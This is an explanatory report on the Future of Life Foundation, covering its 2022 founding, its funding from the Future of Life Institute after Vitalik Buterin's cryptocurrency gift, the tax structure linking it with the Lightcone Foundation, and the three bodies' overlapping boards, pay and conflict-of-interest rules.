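# The Future of Life Foundation: its founding, its structure and its relationship to the Future of Life Institute

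## When and why was the Future of Life Foundation created?

The Future of Life Foundation (the Foundation) is a US charity, created in 2022, that starts new organisations. Its stated mission is to guide "transformative technology" so that it does good and does not lead to catastrophe. The term covers nuclear technology, bioengineering and nanotechnology, but the Foundation expects to focus mostly on artificial intelligence. It shares this mission with a much better-known affiliate, the Future of Life Institute (the Institute), which dates from 2014 and makes grants, does policy work and campaigns for the regulation of AI. Between 2014 and 2022, a gift of cryptocurrency raised the Institute's net assets from about $2.4 million to $537.1 million in a single year.

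### The Institute before 2021

Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded the Institute, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future of Life Institute*. Tallinn had already helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. The Institute launched in May 2014 with a panel of scientists, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Aguirre, a theoretical physicist who is now the Institute's executive director, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that human-level AI seemed decades away at the time, if not centuries, and that the subject was "pleasantly abstract". The founders brought academics, companies and a few policymakers together at conferences, and in 2015 they funded what Aguirre calls the first technical research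 grants in AI safety. Elon Musk provided the seed money for that programme, according to the Institute's *Finances* page.

The Institute incorporated in Pennsylvania and qualified in the same year as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. This status exempts it from federal income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Most exempt organisations must file a public annual return, Form 990, which lists their income, spending, grants, officers and related organisations. Very small ones file a shorter form or an electronic postcard.

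The Institute's early tax returns, which the non-profit newsroom ProPublica collects in *Future Of Life Institute*, show a small operation. In 2020 the Institute took in $482,479, spent $468,809 and paid no salaries. It ended the year with net assets (what it owned less what it owed) of $2,360,211. Its annual income had peaked at $3.3 million in 2016. From 2014 to 2020 it spent about $11.1 million in total.

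### Buterin's gift

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the Institute a very large holding of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. He owned so much of it only because its creators had sent it to him unasked.

The value of such a gift was unclear at the time. Buterin also gave 50 trillion SHIB and 500 units of Ethereum's currency to an Indian Covid relief fund, and Fortune (2021) put the paper value of that donation at more than $1 billion. Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told the magazine that the real amount was probably much lower. Trading in SHIB was thin, so selling trillions of tokens would drive the price down, and he advised the fund to sell slowly.

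The Institute had the same problem, which explains most of the gap between the two large figures on its 2021 return. A US charity records a gift of property at its fair value on receipt, as the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 explain. If the property later sells for less, the original figure stays in the accounts as a contribution and the charity records the shortfall separately as a loss.

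| 2021 | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start | 2,360,211 |
| Contributions | +670,530,459 |
| Investment income | +2,559,652 |
| Loss on sales of assets | −123,558,439 |
| Spending | −16,065,773 |
| Other changes (the remainder) | +1,237,357 |
| Net assets at the end | 537,063,467 |

The $670.5 million therefore largely reflects the tokens' quoted market price, and the $537.1 million is closer to what the Institute could spend. These totals do not separate Buterin's tokens from other gifts, but the Institute had never raised more than $3.3 million in a year, so the tokens must account for nearly all of the contributions. The Institute spent more in 2021 than in the previous seven years combined.

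Buterin said in March 2026 that he had expected the Institute to turn the tokens into only $10 million to $25 million. That was an understandable guess given what Marszalek said in 2021, but it was far too low. The Institute lost a further $150.8 million on investments in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement*. Even if both years' losses are subtracted in full from the gift, roughly $396 million remains, about sixteen times the top of Buterin's range.

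Buterin also objected to the Institute's move from a broad programme on existential risk to cultural and political action, according to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He fears that biosafety restrictions that depend on political enforcement could eventually lead to a ban on open-source AI. He favours open-source defensive technology, such as secure hardware and systems that detect pandemics early, over regulatory control, an approach he calls "d/acc". He did express support for some of the Institute's recent moves.

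Aguirre told Filan that the Institute had taken on more of an advocacy role since its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in advanced AI development. Its spending on media and outreach also rose. In 2022 it spent about $660,000 on them, or 15% of the $4.4 million it spent on its own activities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report*. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on them.

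The Institute calls the gift "unconditional" and states that Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It had already used the word "unconditional" in its annual report for 2022 and its *2023 Annual Report*, both published before he complained. If the gift was unconditional, his complaint is about the Institute's judgement, not a broken promise.

The Institute also says that part of the gift serves as an endowment. In accounting, an endowment is money that a donor requires the charity to keep permanently, usually so that it can live on the returns. Buterin imposed no such requirement, and the Institute held no donor-restricted funds at the end of 2025. Its more recent phrase, "funds functioning as an endowment", is more accurate, because the Institute chooses to treat the money as a long-term reserve and remains free to spend it. Most of the money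 has also left the Institute's books. In 2022 the Institute granted $372.7 million to other charities, among them the Lightcone Foundation, a new Nevada body that holds reserves for the Institute.

### Formed in 2022, at work from 2023

The Foundation was created in 2022, the same year as the large transfers. Some sources date it to 2022 and others to 2023, and both dates are defensible because it was a legal entity with funds in 2022 but did no work until 2023.

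Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*, a profile in a database of US non-profits, lists 2022 as the year of formation and reproduces the main figures from the Foundation's first Form 990. In 2022 the Foundation received $25,025,000 in contributions, earned $10,877 in interest, spent nothing and had no employees. It explained in the return that it had only recently formed and that its financial activity had consisted of receiving funds for an operating budget. The cash would support "research and operations beginning in 2023". The Foundation received its tax exemption in January 2023.

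The interest was less than 0.05% of the balance, so either the money arrived late in the year or the account paid almost nothing. Cause IQ does not name the donor. The Institute is the obvious candidate, since it was giving away hundreds of millions of dollars that year and the new charity was its affiliate.

It is harder to say when the founders first told the public about the Foundation, because no dated launch announcement has been found. The tax authorities received the 2022 return on 17 November 2023, so outsiders could not have learned of the opening grant from it before then. The Institute left the Foundation out of its 2022 and 2023 annual reports, although the 2022 report mentions "a major organizational restructuring" and significant new initiatives. The Foundation's job advertisements *Founder Search and Recruitment Lead* and *Researcher (General)* describe it as "a new organization",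 but neither is dated.

The evidence on the first hire is indirect. When Aguirre spoke to Filan, about ten years after the Institute's launch, he said that the Foundation had a staff of two and had "just recently doubled". It had therefore employed one person for some time before that, probably Josh Jacobson, the only contact besides himself whom Aguirre offered to would-be founders. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, says in its profile *Josh Jacobson* that he was its interim chief operating officer in 2022 and early 2023. A start at the Foundation later in 2023 would fit both that profile and the Foundation's own forecast of when it would begin operating, but neither establishes the month he started.

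The Foundation grew slowly at first. By the time of the interview it had, in Aguirre's words, "sort of fully launched one thing", an AI policy research group called CARMA, and had taken over a conservation project from the Institute.

### The founders' reasons

Aguirre describes the Foundation's role as incubating new organisations, which means providing their first funding, finding their leaders, designing their work and helping to run them in their early days. In its profile on the donation site Every.org, *Future of Life Foundation*, the charity says its primary focus is working out which new organisations would add most to its mission and "causing those to be founded and well-executed".

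The Foundation explains its reasoning most fully in its job advertisements. It starts from the premise that existing efforts to manage dangerous technology leave gaps, some of which need a new organisation. Its staff would look for the gaps, decide what should fill them, and then recruit and fund people to build it. The tentative plan was to create three to five organisations a year for five years, or 15 to 25 in all. The opening grant looks like only initial funding for that many. Split evenly, with nothing held back for the Foundation's own staff, it would come to between $1 million and $1.7 million for each.

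The founders named the fields in which they saw gaps, but not the specific gaps. The general researcher would study AI governance, biosecurity, nuclear conflict, climate change, the recovery of civilisation after a global catastrophe, forecasting and new social institutions. The Foundation mentioned a preliminary list of ideas for organisations that it already felt positive about, but Aguirre confirmed to Filan that no public list existed. Aguirre came closest to giving examples when he discussed the Institute's grants. He singled out the concentration of power through AI, which many people worry about but few study, and the security of computing hardware, which he thought would improve without help but much later than it should. It seems reasonable to suppose that he looked for gaps in the same way when he planned the Foundation, though he did not say so.

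The founders also wrote that they did not know "how narrow or expansive" the Foundation's activities would be, and they left open the possibility of coordinating the work of other organisations in the field.

These reasons for starting new organisations do not explain why the Institute needed a second charity to do it. There is no explanation in Aguirre's interview, the advertisements, the Every.org profile or the Institute's annual reports.

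The work did not obviously require a separate body. The Institute already listed "the development of institutions" as part of its mission. In 2022 it also recommended a grant of $1,113,685 from its own budget for Wise Ancestors, a young organisation that stores genetic material from threatened species. This is the conservation project that the Foundation later took over. The founders did not firmly separate the two bodies when they began hiring, as the advertisements told applicants that their employer might be either the Foundation or the Institute.

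The Foundation was created in the year when the Institute was reorganising itself and moving most of its new wealth into other charities, so it may have been part of that larger rearrangement. Another possible motive was to keep new organisations at a distance from the Institute's campaigning. The open letter that made the Institute a prominent campaigner cannot have prompted the decision, since it came out in March 2023, after the Foundation had formed. But the Institute was pressing the European Commission over the EU's AI Act as early as August 2021, and its founders could have seen by then that a research group or a conservation project might not want to be associated with a lobbyist. The Foundation's name fits poorly with this motive, because it links the new charity to the Institute.

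## What is the Foundation in law, and how does money reach it and the Institute?

The Institute's legal purpose is to support the Foundation, although the Institute is eight years older and supplied the Foundation's opening budget. The Lightcone Foundation (Lightcone), which holds most of the reserves that can be traced, has the same legal purpose. Under US tax law, this arrangement allows the Institute and Lightcone to get their money from very few sources without becoming private foundations. That may be one reason for having a second charity, though the founders' interviews and job advertisements do not mention it.

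### Private foundations, public charities and supporting organisations

Section 509(a) of the tax code treats every 501(c)(3) charity as a private foundation unless it fits one of a few exceptions, in which case it is a public charity. The typical private foundation gets its money from one person, family or company, and the law imposes extra rules on it because few outsiders have a stake in watching it. It pays a 1.39% tax on its net investment income and must generally distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year. It can do very little business with its own insiders, even on fair terms, and it owes a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying.

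Private foundations file a separate return, Form 990-PF, as ProPublica notes. A 501(c)(3) organization "other than a private foundation" that files the ordinary Form 990, such as Partnership on AI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2026), also completes an attachment, Schedule A, where it states which exception it relies on.

The most familiar exception covers publicly supported charities. Under the main test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public, and one donor's gifts count as public only up to 2% of the total. If one donor gives $4 million of the $10 million a charity receives over five years, only $200,000 of that gift counts towards the public share. Grants from government bodies and other publicly supported charities usually count in full. A charity with a public share as low as 10% can sometimes qualify on other evidence, and a new charity does not have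 to pass the test in its first five years. Section 509(a)(2) sets a variant of the test for charities that also earn fees.

A supporting organisation under section 509(a)(3) counts as a public charity because it has a close tie to a publicly supported one, so it does not need a broad base of donors itself. It must operate exclusively to benefit that charity, perform its functions or carry out its purposes.

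The law sorts supporting organisations by the kind of tie:

- **Type I:** the supported charity controls the supporting organisation, usually by appointing most of its board, much as a parent company controls a subsidiary.
- **Type II:** the same people control or manage both bodies.
- **Type III:** the two have separate leadership, and the supporting organisation must show in other ways that it responds to the supported charity's needs.

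A Type II label therefore reveals nothing about which body is older, richer or more active.

### Which body supports which

Lightcone described itself as a Type II supporting organisation in its first return, for 2022, which the database Siviq reproduces. It listed one supported organisation, the Foundation, which its governing documents identify by name. It also ticked a box to indicate that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had confirmed its Type II status in writing. Holdings' *Lightcone Foundation*, a profile in another charity database, dates its tax exemption to June 2023.

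Lightcone had to list its related organisations in the same return. It listed the Foundation as a publicly supported charity legally based in California, and the Institute as a Type II supporting organisation legally based in Pennsylvania.

The Institute had thus become a supporting organisation by the 2022 tax year. Lightcone's list does not name the charity that the Institute supported then, but Schedule A of the Institute's own 2024 return, also on Siviq, lists the Foundation as its only supported organisation. The Institute's stated mission begins "to support the Future of Life Foundation". The Foundation formed in 2022, so the tie cannot be older than that. The Institute's audited accounts for 2025 also place it under section 509(a)(3). In 2024 the Institute did not tick the box for written confirmation of the category, which Lightcone had ticked in 2022.

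The support consists mostly of work toward a shared mission. In 2024 the Institute counted all $17,399,051 of its expenses as support for the Foundation, yet its list of grants contains no payment to the Foundation. In 2022 Lightcone likewise counted a $10 million grant to a different charity as support for the Foundation. Schedule A requires a supporting organisation to explain any help it gives to outsiders, and both organisations gave nearly the same explanation, that their grants served the mission of the Foundation, which "has the same mission" as they do. On this reading, anything the Institute does for its own mission also supports the Foundation. The statute's phrase about carrying out a charity's purposes gives this reading some basis. The IRS confirmed Lightcone's category, but that does not mean it approved each grant.

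### Why the younger charity is the supported one

The Institute would have struggled to remain a publicly supported charity after 2021. Its total income from 2017 to 2020 was about $7.9 million, on ProPublica's figures, and in 2021 it received $670.5 million in contributions, nearly all of it from Buterin. Even if all the earlier income had come from the general public, it would have made up little more than 1% of the five-year total. The rules let a charity leave some unusual and unexpected gifts out of the calculation, and Buterin's gift of memecoins might have qualified. But the Institute could not pass the public support test today, because it now gets almost all of its income from Lightcone, a supporting organisation whose grants are subject to the 2% limit.

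Private foundation status would have seriously hampered the Institute's campaigning. The Institute reported $401,201 of lobbying expenses in 2024, on which a private foundation would have owed penalty tax. As a public charity, it may spend up to $1 million a year on lobbying, a limit its spokesman Ben Cumming mentioned to Politico for *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024).

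Lightcone does no lobbying, and it benefits mainly by not paying the tax on investment income. It is also exempt from the 5% payout rule, but that has made no difference so far, because it gave away about $46 million in 2023 and 2024 combined, several times the minimum the rule would have required.

For this to work, the Institute and Lightcone needed a publicly supported charity with the same control and purposes. They already had a related charity with public status, the Improve the News Foundation, to which the Institute gave $3.25 million in 2021. But its purpose, free access to unbiased news, is too narrow to cover work on AI and nuclear war. A new charity with the Institute's own mission statement met the need much better. This is an inference from the filings, and tax need not have been the main motive, since the Foundation does real work of its own.

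The arrangement's weak point is the Foundation's own status as a public charity. All the contributions it received in 2022 came from the Institute. If 2022 counts as its first tax year, its five-year grace period ends with 2026 and it must show public support from its 2027 return onwards. If it failed to do so, the Institute and Lightcone would have to find another charity to support or qualify as public charities in some other way. Who has funded the Foundation since 2023 therefore matters to all three.

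### The transfers of 2022

In 2022, the Institute gave away $372.7 million and lost money on its investments, which reduced its net assets to $11.6 million, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*.

Kindora, a database for grant-seekers, lists the Institute's US recipients. The two largest entries are $162,587,667 "to establish the Lightcone Foundation" and $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Foundation. Kindora wrongly dates both to 2025. Lightcone reported receiving exactly the first sum in 2022, and Cause IQ lists the Foundation's contributions for that year as exactly $25,025,000. This match also confirms that the Institute provided the Foundation's opening budget.

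According to Grantable, a similar database, the Institute made five US grants in 2022. Grantable's yearly totals make it possible to identify them among Kindora's entries. Besides the two large ones, they were $2,950,000 to the Improve the News Foundation, $1,113,685 to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance for the Wise Ancestors project, and $161,865 to the Good Ventures Foundation for an AI fellowship programme. The five total $191.8 million, which leaves about $181 million, more than Lightcone received.

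That money probably went abroad. A charity names its US grantees in one schedule of Form 990 and reports foreign grants in another, by region and without names. Lightcone's 2022 return lists a related organisation in Geneva, Future of Life Institute Europe, and gives its activity as "grantmaking". It is the obvious candidate to have received most or all of the missing sum, but no published document confirms this.

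Cumming's account to Bordelon is compatible with this. He said that the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to other non-profits that mainly manage assets, and he called this arrangement a "routine setup" for charities with large resources. The Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2022 did not mention the transfers.

Lightcone had no employees. It received $112.6 million of its opening grant in publicly traded securities and the other $50 million in cash. At the end of 2022 it held $147.7 million, mostly in traded securities, with $11.6 million in closely held companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds. It classed the whole amount as subject to donor restrictions. Buterin had attached no conditions to his gift, so the Institute evidently added some when it passed the money on, but the terms are not public.

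### How the Institute lives on Lightcone

Since 2023 the main flow has run the other way, from Lightcone back to the Institute.

| Payer | Recipient | Year | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Lightcone | 2022 | 162,587,667 |
| Institute | Foundation | 2022 | 25,025,000 |
| Institute | Unnamed, probably abroad | 2022 | about 181,000,000 |
| Lightcone | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2022 | 10,000,000 |
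| Institute | Lightcone | 2023 | 6,511,558 |
| Lightcone | Institute | 2023 | 4,250,000 |
| Lightcone | Institute | 2024 | 21,050,000 |
| Lightcone | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2023–24 | 10,750,000 |
| Lightcone | Institute | 2025 | 45,197,838 |

Kindora lists Lightcone's 2023 and 2024 grants under 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* give the correct years, recording gifts of investments worth exactly $4,250,000 in 2023 and $21,050,000 in 2024. They also show that Lightcone gives securities, which the Institute sells when it needs cash.

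Lightcone provided 87% of the Institute's contributions in 2023 and more than 99% in both 2024 and 2025. All other donors together gave the Institute $36,821 in 2025. The Institute ended 2025 with net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks at that year's rate of spending.

In its 2022 report, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Buterin's gift "helps to guarantee our independence". The money frees the Institute from having to please outside donors, but Lightcone owns the reserve that pays the Institute's bills, so the Institute depends on Lightcone's willingness to keep giving. Lightcone is unlikely to stop while the same people control both organizations.

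The split also complicates the Institute's description of the money as "funds functioning as an endowment", the accountants' term for a quasi-endowment. On Form 990, charities report whether they hold an endowment or quasi-endowment, directly or through a related organisation. The Institute answered no for 2024, as Lightcone had for 2022.

Lightcone could afford its grants up to 2024. Kindora lists its assets as $174.4 million on its latest return, apparently for 2024. That is more than it held at the end of 2022, so investment gains or new gifts must have more than covered what it paid out. The 2025 grant is much larger, and without further gains or gifts, $174.4 million would cover about four years of payments to the Institute at that level.

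Lightcone's remaining grants in 2023 and 2024 went to three related charities: $8 million to the Improve the News Foundation, $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation and $40,000 to the Civil Liberties Foundation. The Foundation is the one charity Lightcone exists to support, but Kindora lists no grant to it from Lightcone.

### The Foundation's money since 2023

Some money may have reached the Foundation through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity, often a community foundation. The sponsor legally owns the money a donor puts in, but it usually makes the grants the donor recommends. The sponsor publishes a list of its grantees but does not have to disclose which account funded each grant, so outsiders cannot trace a gift through the fund.

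Lightcone opened such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022 and told the IRS that it "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. By the end of 2024, Lightcone had given the community foundation $20.75 million. The Institute had given the community foundation $10 million in 2021 for charitable work to support the Institute's mission, though Kindora's entry does not specify a donor-advised fund.

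The Foundation's accounts would show whether it received any of this money, but Holdings has only the Foundation's 2022 return. The absence of other returns is weak evidence that the Foundation failed to file them, since Holdings also has no return for Lightcone, which certainly filed one.

Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, records funding of $16 million for the Foundation in 2023 and $18 million in 2024. The Institute cannot have paid those sums, because its accounts show that its grants to all charities came to $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024. The Foundation is not among its listed recipients for either year.

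Impala, another database, also points to a different payer. It lists the Institute's $25 million as 32% of the Foundation's recorded funding, which implies a total of about $78 million. The only other funder it identifies publicly is the donation site Every.org, with $100,000. By these figures, about $53 million must have come from elsewhere. Longterm Wiki's figures for 2022 to 2024 total only $59 million, so either the Foundation received about $19 million more after 2024 or one of the two sources is wrong. Impala also dates the Institute's grant to 2024, two years late, so its other numbers may also be wrong.

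The money could plausibly have come from the donor-advised fund. Excluding the Institute's grants for specific projects, Lightcone and the Institute gave the community foundation $30.75 million, close to the $34 million that Longterm Wiki records for 2023 and 2024. This route would also help the Foundation with its public support test, because a grant from a community foundation normally counts in full as public support, even if the money originally came from a single donor. The money could also have come from the body in Geneva, if it holds the missing $181 million, or from donors with no connection to the Institute.

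Even less is public about what the Foundation spends. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 accounts, at the end of the year the Foundation owed the Institute $959,308 for payroll and other costs the Institute had paid on its behalf, and the Institute owed the Foundation $430,343 for consulting fees. These are unpaid balances, so they confirm that the Foundation was active but do not show its annual budget. The full figures should be obtainable, since US law requires a charity to give a copy of its three most recent returns to anyone who asks.

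## Who runs the Foundation, and how far do its people overlap with the Institute's?

Anthony Aguirre is president of both the Foundation and the Institute, and founders of the Institute held most of the seats on the Foundation's board in 2022. The staffs overlap less. The Foundation's chief operating officer and at least one of its researchers do not appear on the Institute's staff list, although the Institute pays some of the Foundation's payroll and bills the Foundation for it.

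### Leaders and staff

Aguirre is also a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-founder of the forecasting platform Metaculus. His work as the Foundation's president consists of "sourcing and developing ambitious ideas", according to *Professor Anthony Aguirre*, a profile by the Lifeboat Foundation, an unrelated non-profit that he advises.

Aguirre probably does not manage the Foundation day to day. The Institute's 2024 return, which Civic Intelligence (the service behind Siviq) reproduces, lists him as working 38 hours a week at the Institute and apparently two hours across all related organisations. These figures are rough. For 2022, Lightcone listed Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark as working 39 hours each at related organisations, while the Institute put Tegmark's time there at 33. But even if two hours is far too low, Aguirre would still be only a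 part-time president of the Foundation.

The other known leader is Josh Jacobson, the chief operating officer. He sits on the board of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. His MATS profile, *Josh Jacobson*, lists earlier work for METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, and for Anthropic, FAR.AI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He has also worked for the World Bank and PepsiCo. According to FAR.AI's profile, also titled *Josh Jacobson*, he stayed on as an adviser after his interim post there ended in early 2023. The Institute is not among his listed employers, so the Foundation seems to have hired him from elsewhere in the field.

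Oliver Sourbut is a researcher at the Foundation who also supervises MATS scholars. He works on using AI to improve human reasoning, from individual judgement to the decisions of whole societies. The Institute has given this work some publicity by interviewing him about it on its podcast.

It is unclear how many people the Foundation employed in late 2026. MATS's *Oliver Sourbut* describes "a small, sharp team of researchers", which suggests the Foundation has grown since Aguirre told Filan it had a staff of two, but gives no number. The Institute is much larger. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* listed 38 staff in mid-2026, including Aguirre, and more than half of them worked on policy.

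### The three boards

The Institute has five directors, all of them founders. Four of the five made up Lightcone's whole board in 2022. The Foundation's board is harder to reconstruct because Cause IQ names only two officers from its 2022 return.

| | Institute, 2026 | Foundation | Lightcone, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre | President and CEO | President | Secretary |
| Max Tegmark | Chair | Unconfirmed | President |
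| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Secretary | Treasurer (2022) | Treasurer |
| Jaan Tallinn | Director | Unconfirmed | Director |
| Victoria Krakovna | Director | Unconfirmed | No seat |

Lightcone's return, on Siviq, fills some of the gaps. A Type II supporting organisation has to state whether a majority of its directors also form a majority of the supported charity's board, and Lightcone answered yes. A majority of four is three, so at least three of Lightcone's directors sat on the Foundation's board in 2022, including at least one of Tegmark and Tallinn.

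Krakovna's position is less certain. She had no seat at Lightcone in 2022 but may have had one at the Foundation. Cause IQ logged five new names for the Foundation in December 2023 but displays only Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark. The other three could be Tegmark, Tallinn and Krakovna. However, Cause IQ lists Aguirre twice, so there may be fewer than three other people.

Tegmark may have been the Foundation's first president. Cause IQ lists Aguirre's title in the 2022 return as "Secretary / President", which would make sense if he began as secretary and later became president. At both the Institute and Lightcone in 2022, Tegmark was president, Aguirre secretary and Chita-Tegmark treasurer, and the Foundation could easily have started with the same officers in the same roles.

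The evidence is not conclusive. Civic Intelligence's *Max Tegmark* lists his posts at six organisations, not including the Foundation, but it also omits his 2024 presidency of the Institute. When two people hold the same title in these returns, that does not reliably show that one succeeded the other. The Institute's 2024 return lists both Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark as board secretary, and it discloses a family relationship between the president and the treasurer but lists no treasurer.

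Lightcone also had to name the direct controllers of each of its related organisations. It listed itself and the Geneva affiliate as controllers of both the Foundation and the Institute, and listed the Foundation and the Institute as controllers of each other. This would be circular as a chain of command, so it makes sense only as a description of one small group of people who control all four bodies through their board seats.

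Aguirre still sat on the boards of the Foundation and Lightcone when the Institute's auditors reported on 2025. He was also on the boards of European and Asian affiliates, and of Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors, and the Windfall Trust.

### How many directors are independent?

Each charity reports on Form 990 how many of its voting directors are independent. Broadly, an independent director takes no salary from the charity or its related organisations, earns no more than small fees from them, and has no significant business dealings with them, personally or through family.

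Lightcone counted one of its four directors as independent in 2022. It did not name the director, but the Institute paid Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark that year, which leaves Tallinn. He is independent only financially. He helped found the Institute, has donated to it and sits on its board, so he could hardly judge its dealings with Lightcone as an outsider.

Lightcone also disclosed that its president, Tegmark, and its treasurer, Chita-Tegmark, have a family relationship. They are married, according to the Improve the News Foundation's 2024 return, also on Civic Intelligence. They are that charity's only two directors, and it counted neither as independent.

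The Institute's board is somewhat more balanced. Tallinn and Krakovna have never taken pay from the Institute, so two of its five directors probably meet the Form 990 definition of independence.

### What the directors earn

The Institute paid its directors nothing before 2021. Their pay rose sharply after Buterin's gift, according to figures ProPublica collects from the Institute's tax returns. The figures exclude benefits, which added $38,783 to Aguirre's pay in 2024.

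| US dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, from the Institute | 62,118 | 391,144 | 466,686 | 474,839 |
| Tegmark, from the Institute | 0 | 466,421 | 0 | 0 |
| Tegmark, from a related organisation | 0 | 0 | 409,755 | 457,840 |
| Chita-Tegmark, from the Institute | 0 | 91,827 | 27,077 | 0 |

The Institute reported that related organisations paid Aguirre nothing in 2023 or 2024. The Foundation is a related organisation, so he drew no separate salary for running it.

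A subcommittee of independent directors set the Institute's executive pay in 2024. It considered pay for similar jobs at US non-profits of similar size and each executive's previous earnings. Its members were presumably Tallinn and Krakovna, since they were the only directors who were unpaid and had no family tie to someone who was paid. Civic Intelligence calculates that the Institute's top officer earned more than the top officers of 91% of similar non-profits.

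The Institute did not name the related organisation that paid Tegmark. Four candidates on Lightcone's list are unlikely, because the Improve the News Foundation, the Beneficial AI Foundation, the Civil Liberties Foundation and the Social AI Research Institute all reported paying him nothing themselves in those years. That leaves the Foundation, Lightcone, the Geneva affiliate and perhaps a newer body. Civic Intelligence does show $457,840 in "benefits" beside his post at the Beneficial AI Foundation, but it evidently uses that column for pay from related organisations, since it puts his 2022 salary from the Institute in the same column beside his post at Lightcone.

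The Foundation is the best guess for which body paid Tegmark after his salary moved in 2023. His reported hours for 2024 were 16 a week at the Institute, two at the Beneficial AI Foundation and one at the Improve the News Foundation. Whichever body paid him was therefore paying mainly for his work for the Institute, and could have expected the Institute to pay it back. The Institute first owed money to related organisations at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, its only such debt was to the Foundation, for consulting fees the Foundation had paid on its behalf. But the Institute does not name the consultants, and its accounts for 2023 and 2024 do not identify the creditor, so the debts could be unrelated to Tegmark's salary.

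In 2025 the Institute again paid two directors itself, according to its audited accounts. One received $470,826 through the payroll and the other $333,185 in consulting fees. The first is almost certainly Aguirre, whose 2024 salary was within $5,000 of that. The second may be Tegmark, the only other director who had earned close to that much in earlier years.

### Shared staff costs

The Institute and the Foundation share costs under a formal agreement, which explains why they owed each other money at the end of 2025. The Foundation owed the Institute $959,308 and the Institute owed the Foundation $430,343, so the Foundation's net debt was $528,965.

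This sharing has grown quickly. All related organisations together owed the Future of Life Institute $135,815 at the end of 2023 and $551,333 at the end of 2024, according to its accounts for those years. By the end of 2025 they owed $1,125,225, and the Foundation owed 85% of that. The Foundation's debt rose by at least $408,000 in 2025, even assuming it had owed the entire 2024 total.

The debt also gives a rough idea of the size of the Foundation's staff. The Institute's payroll in 2024 averaged about $123,000 for each of its 29 employees. At that rate, the $959,308 owed would pay nearly eight people for a year. The staff could be smaller, because the debt includes other costs and may cover more than one year. It could also be larger, because the Foundation may have already repaid some bills and may pay some people directly.

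At the end of 2025, the Foundation's debt to the Institute was more than a fifth of the Institute's net assets. An ordinary employer with such small reserves would be unlikely to let a client owe so much, but the Institute can count on Lightcone for cash.

The two bodies also share an address, a suite in Campbell, California, where the Foundation has its office and Aguirre keeps the Institute's financial records. Lightcone was more self-contained in 2022, when it reported no shared staff and no reimbursements to or from related organisations.

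### Conflicts of interest

A charity has no shareholders, so its directors are the main check on how it spends its money. Overlapping boards weaken this check when two charities deal with each other. Someone has to decide how to split a shared salary between the Institute and the Foundation, and how much of its reserve Lightcone should give away each year. If the same people decide for both sides, nobody represents the interests of just one.

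The three bodies' shared mission makes this less of a concern, because a deal that favours one at another's expense still leaves the money serving the same cause. The overlap is also a legal requirement for Lightcone and the Institute as Type II supporting organisations. The risk is greater for a donor who wants to fund the Foundation's new organisations but not the Institute's campaigns, because the way the bodies divide their costs could affect what that donor's money pays for.

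The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, which its board adopted in February 2024, covers directors, officers, committee members and staff. It defines a potential conflict to include a "conflicting fiduciary duty" as well as a financial interest, so a director's duty to another charity can count. A director who has a potential conflict must tell the board. If the director does not, any colleague who knows of the potential conflict should raise it.

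The director may then give the board information but must leave the meeting while the others discuss and vote on whether a real conflict exists. If they find one, the director leaves again for the vote on the transaction. The remaining directors must consider whether the transaction is fair and in the Institute's interest, and whether the Institute could reasonably get better terms elsewhere.

The Institute has separate rules for pay. Anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from the Institute must stay out of decisions on the pay of directors, officers and other influential people. In those decisions, the board must use comparable salaries and record its reasons. If the Institute shares an employee with another organisation, the board may accept the salary that organisation set, provided it first finds that the organisation has sound procedures. If this rule applied to Tegmark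 in 2024, the safeguard depended on the procedures of an employer that the Institute has not publicly identified.

These rules suit cases where one director stands to gain and the other four do not, but they work less well between related charities. If every director who sat on both boards in 2022 had left the room, the Institute would have had only Krakovna remaining and Lightcone would have had no one.

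The policy avoids this result because a director's post at another organisation does not "by itself" create a conflict when the Institute develops a project with that organisation. The board assesses the partnership under the general rules and a separate policy on cooperatively developed projects.

The Institute's conflict reporting is consistent with this lenient reading. Its board reviewed every director's annual disclosure for 2024 and identified no conflicts, although the Institute shared costs with related organisations that year and received nearly all its income from Lightcone. Lightcone identified none for 2022, when its opening grant came from a charity whose board included all four of Lightcone's directors. ProPublica does flag the Institute's 2022 return as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions, but gives no details.

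The Future of Life Institute's public account of its independence deals mainly with donors. The Institute's teams develop policy positions, and its five directors check that these fit the mission. Tallinn, a past donor, takes part under the same conflict rules as the other directors, and the Institute states that no other donor, past or present, influences its positions. That assurance is hard to apply to Lightcone, the Institute's main funder, because at least one of Lightcone's directors, Aguirre, also runs the Institute.

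## How is starting new organisations divided from the Institute's grants and advocacy?

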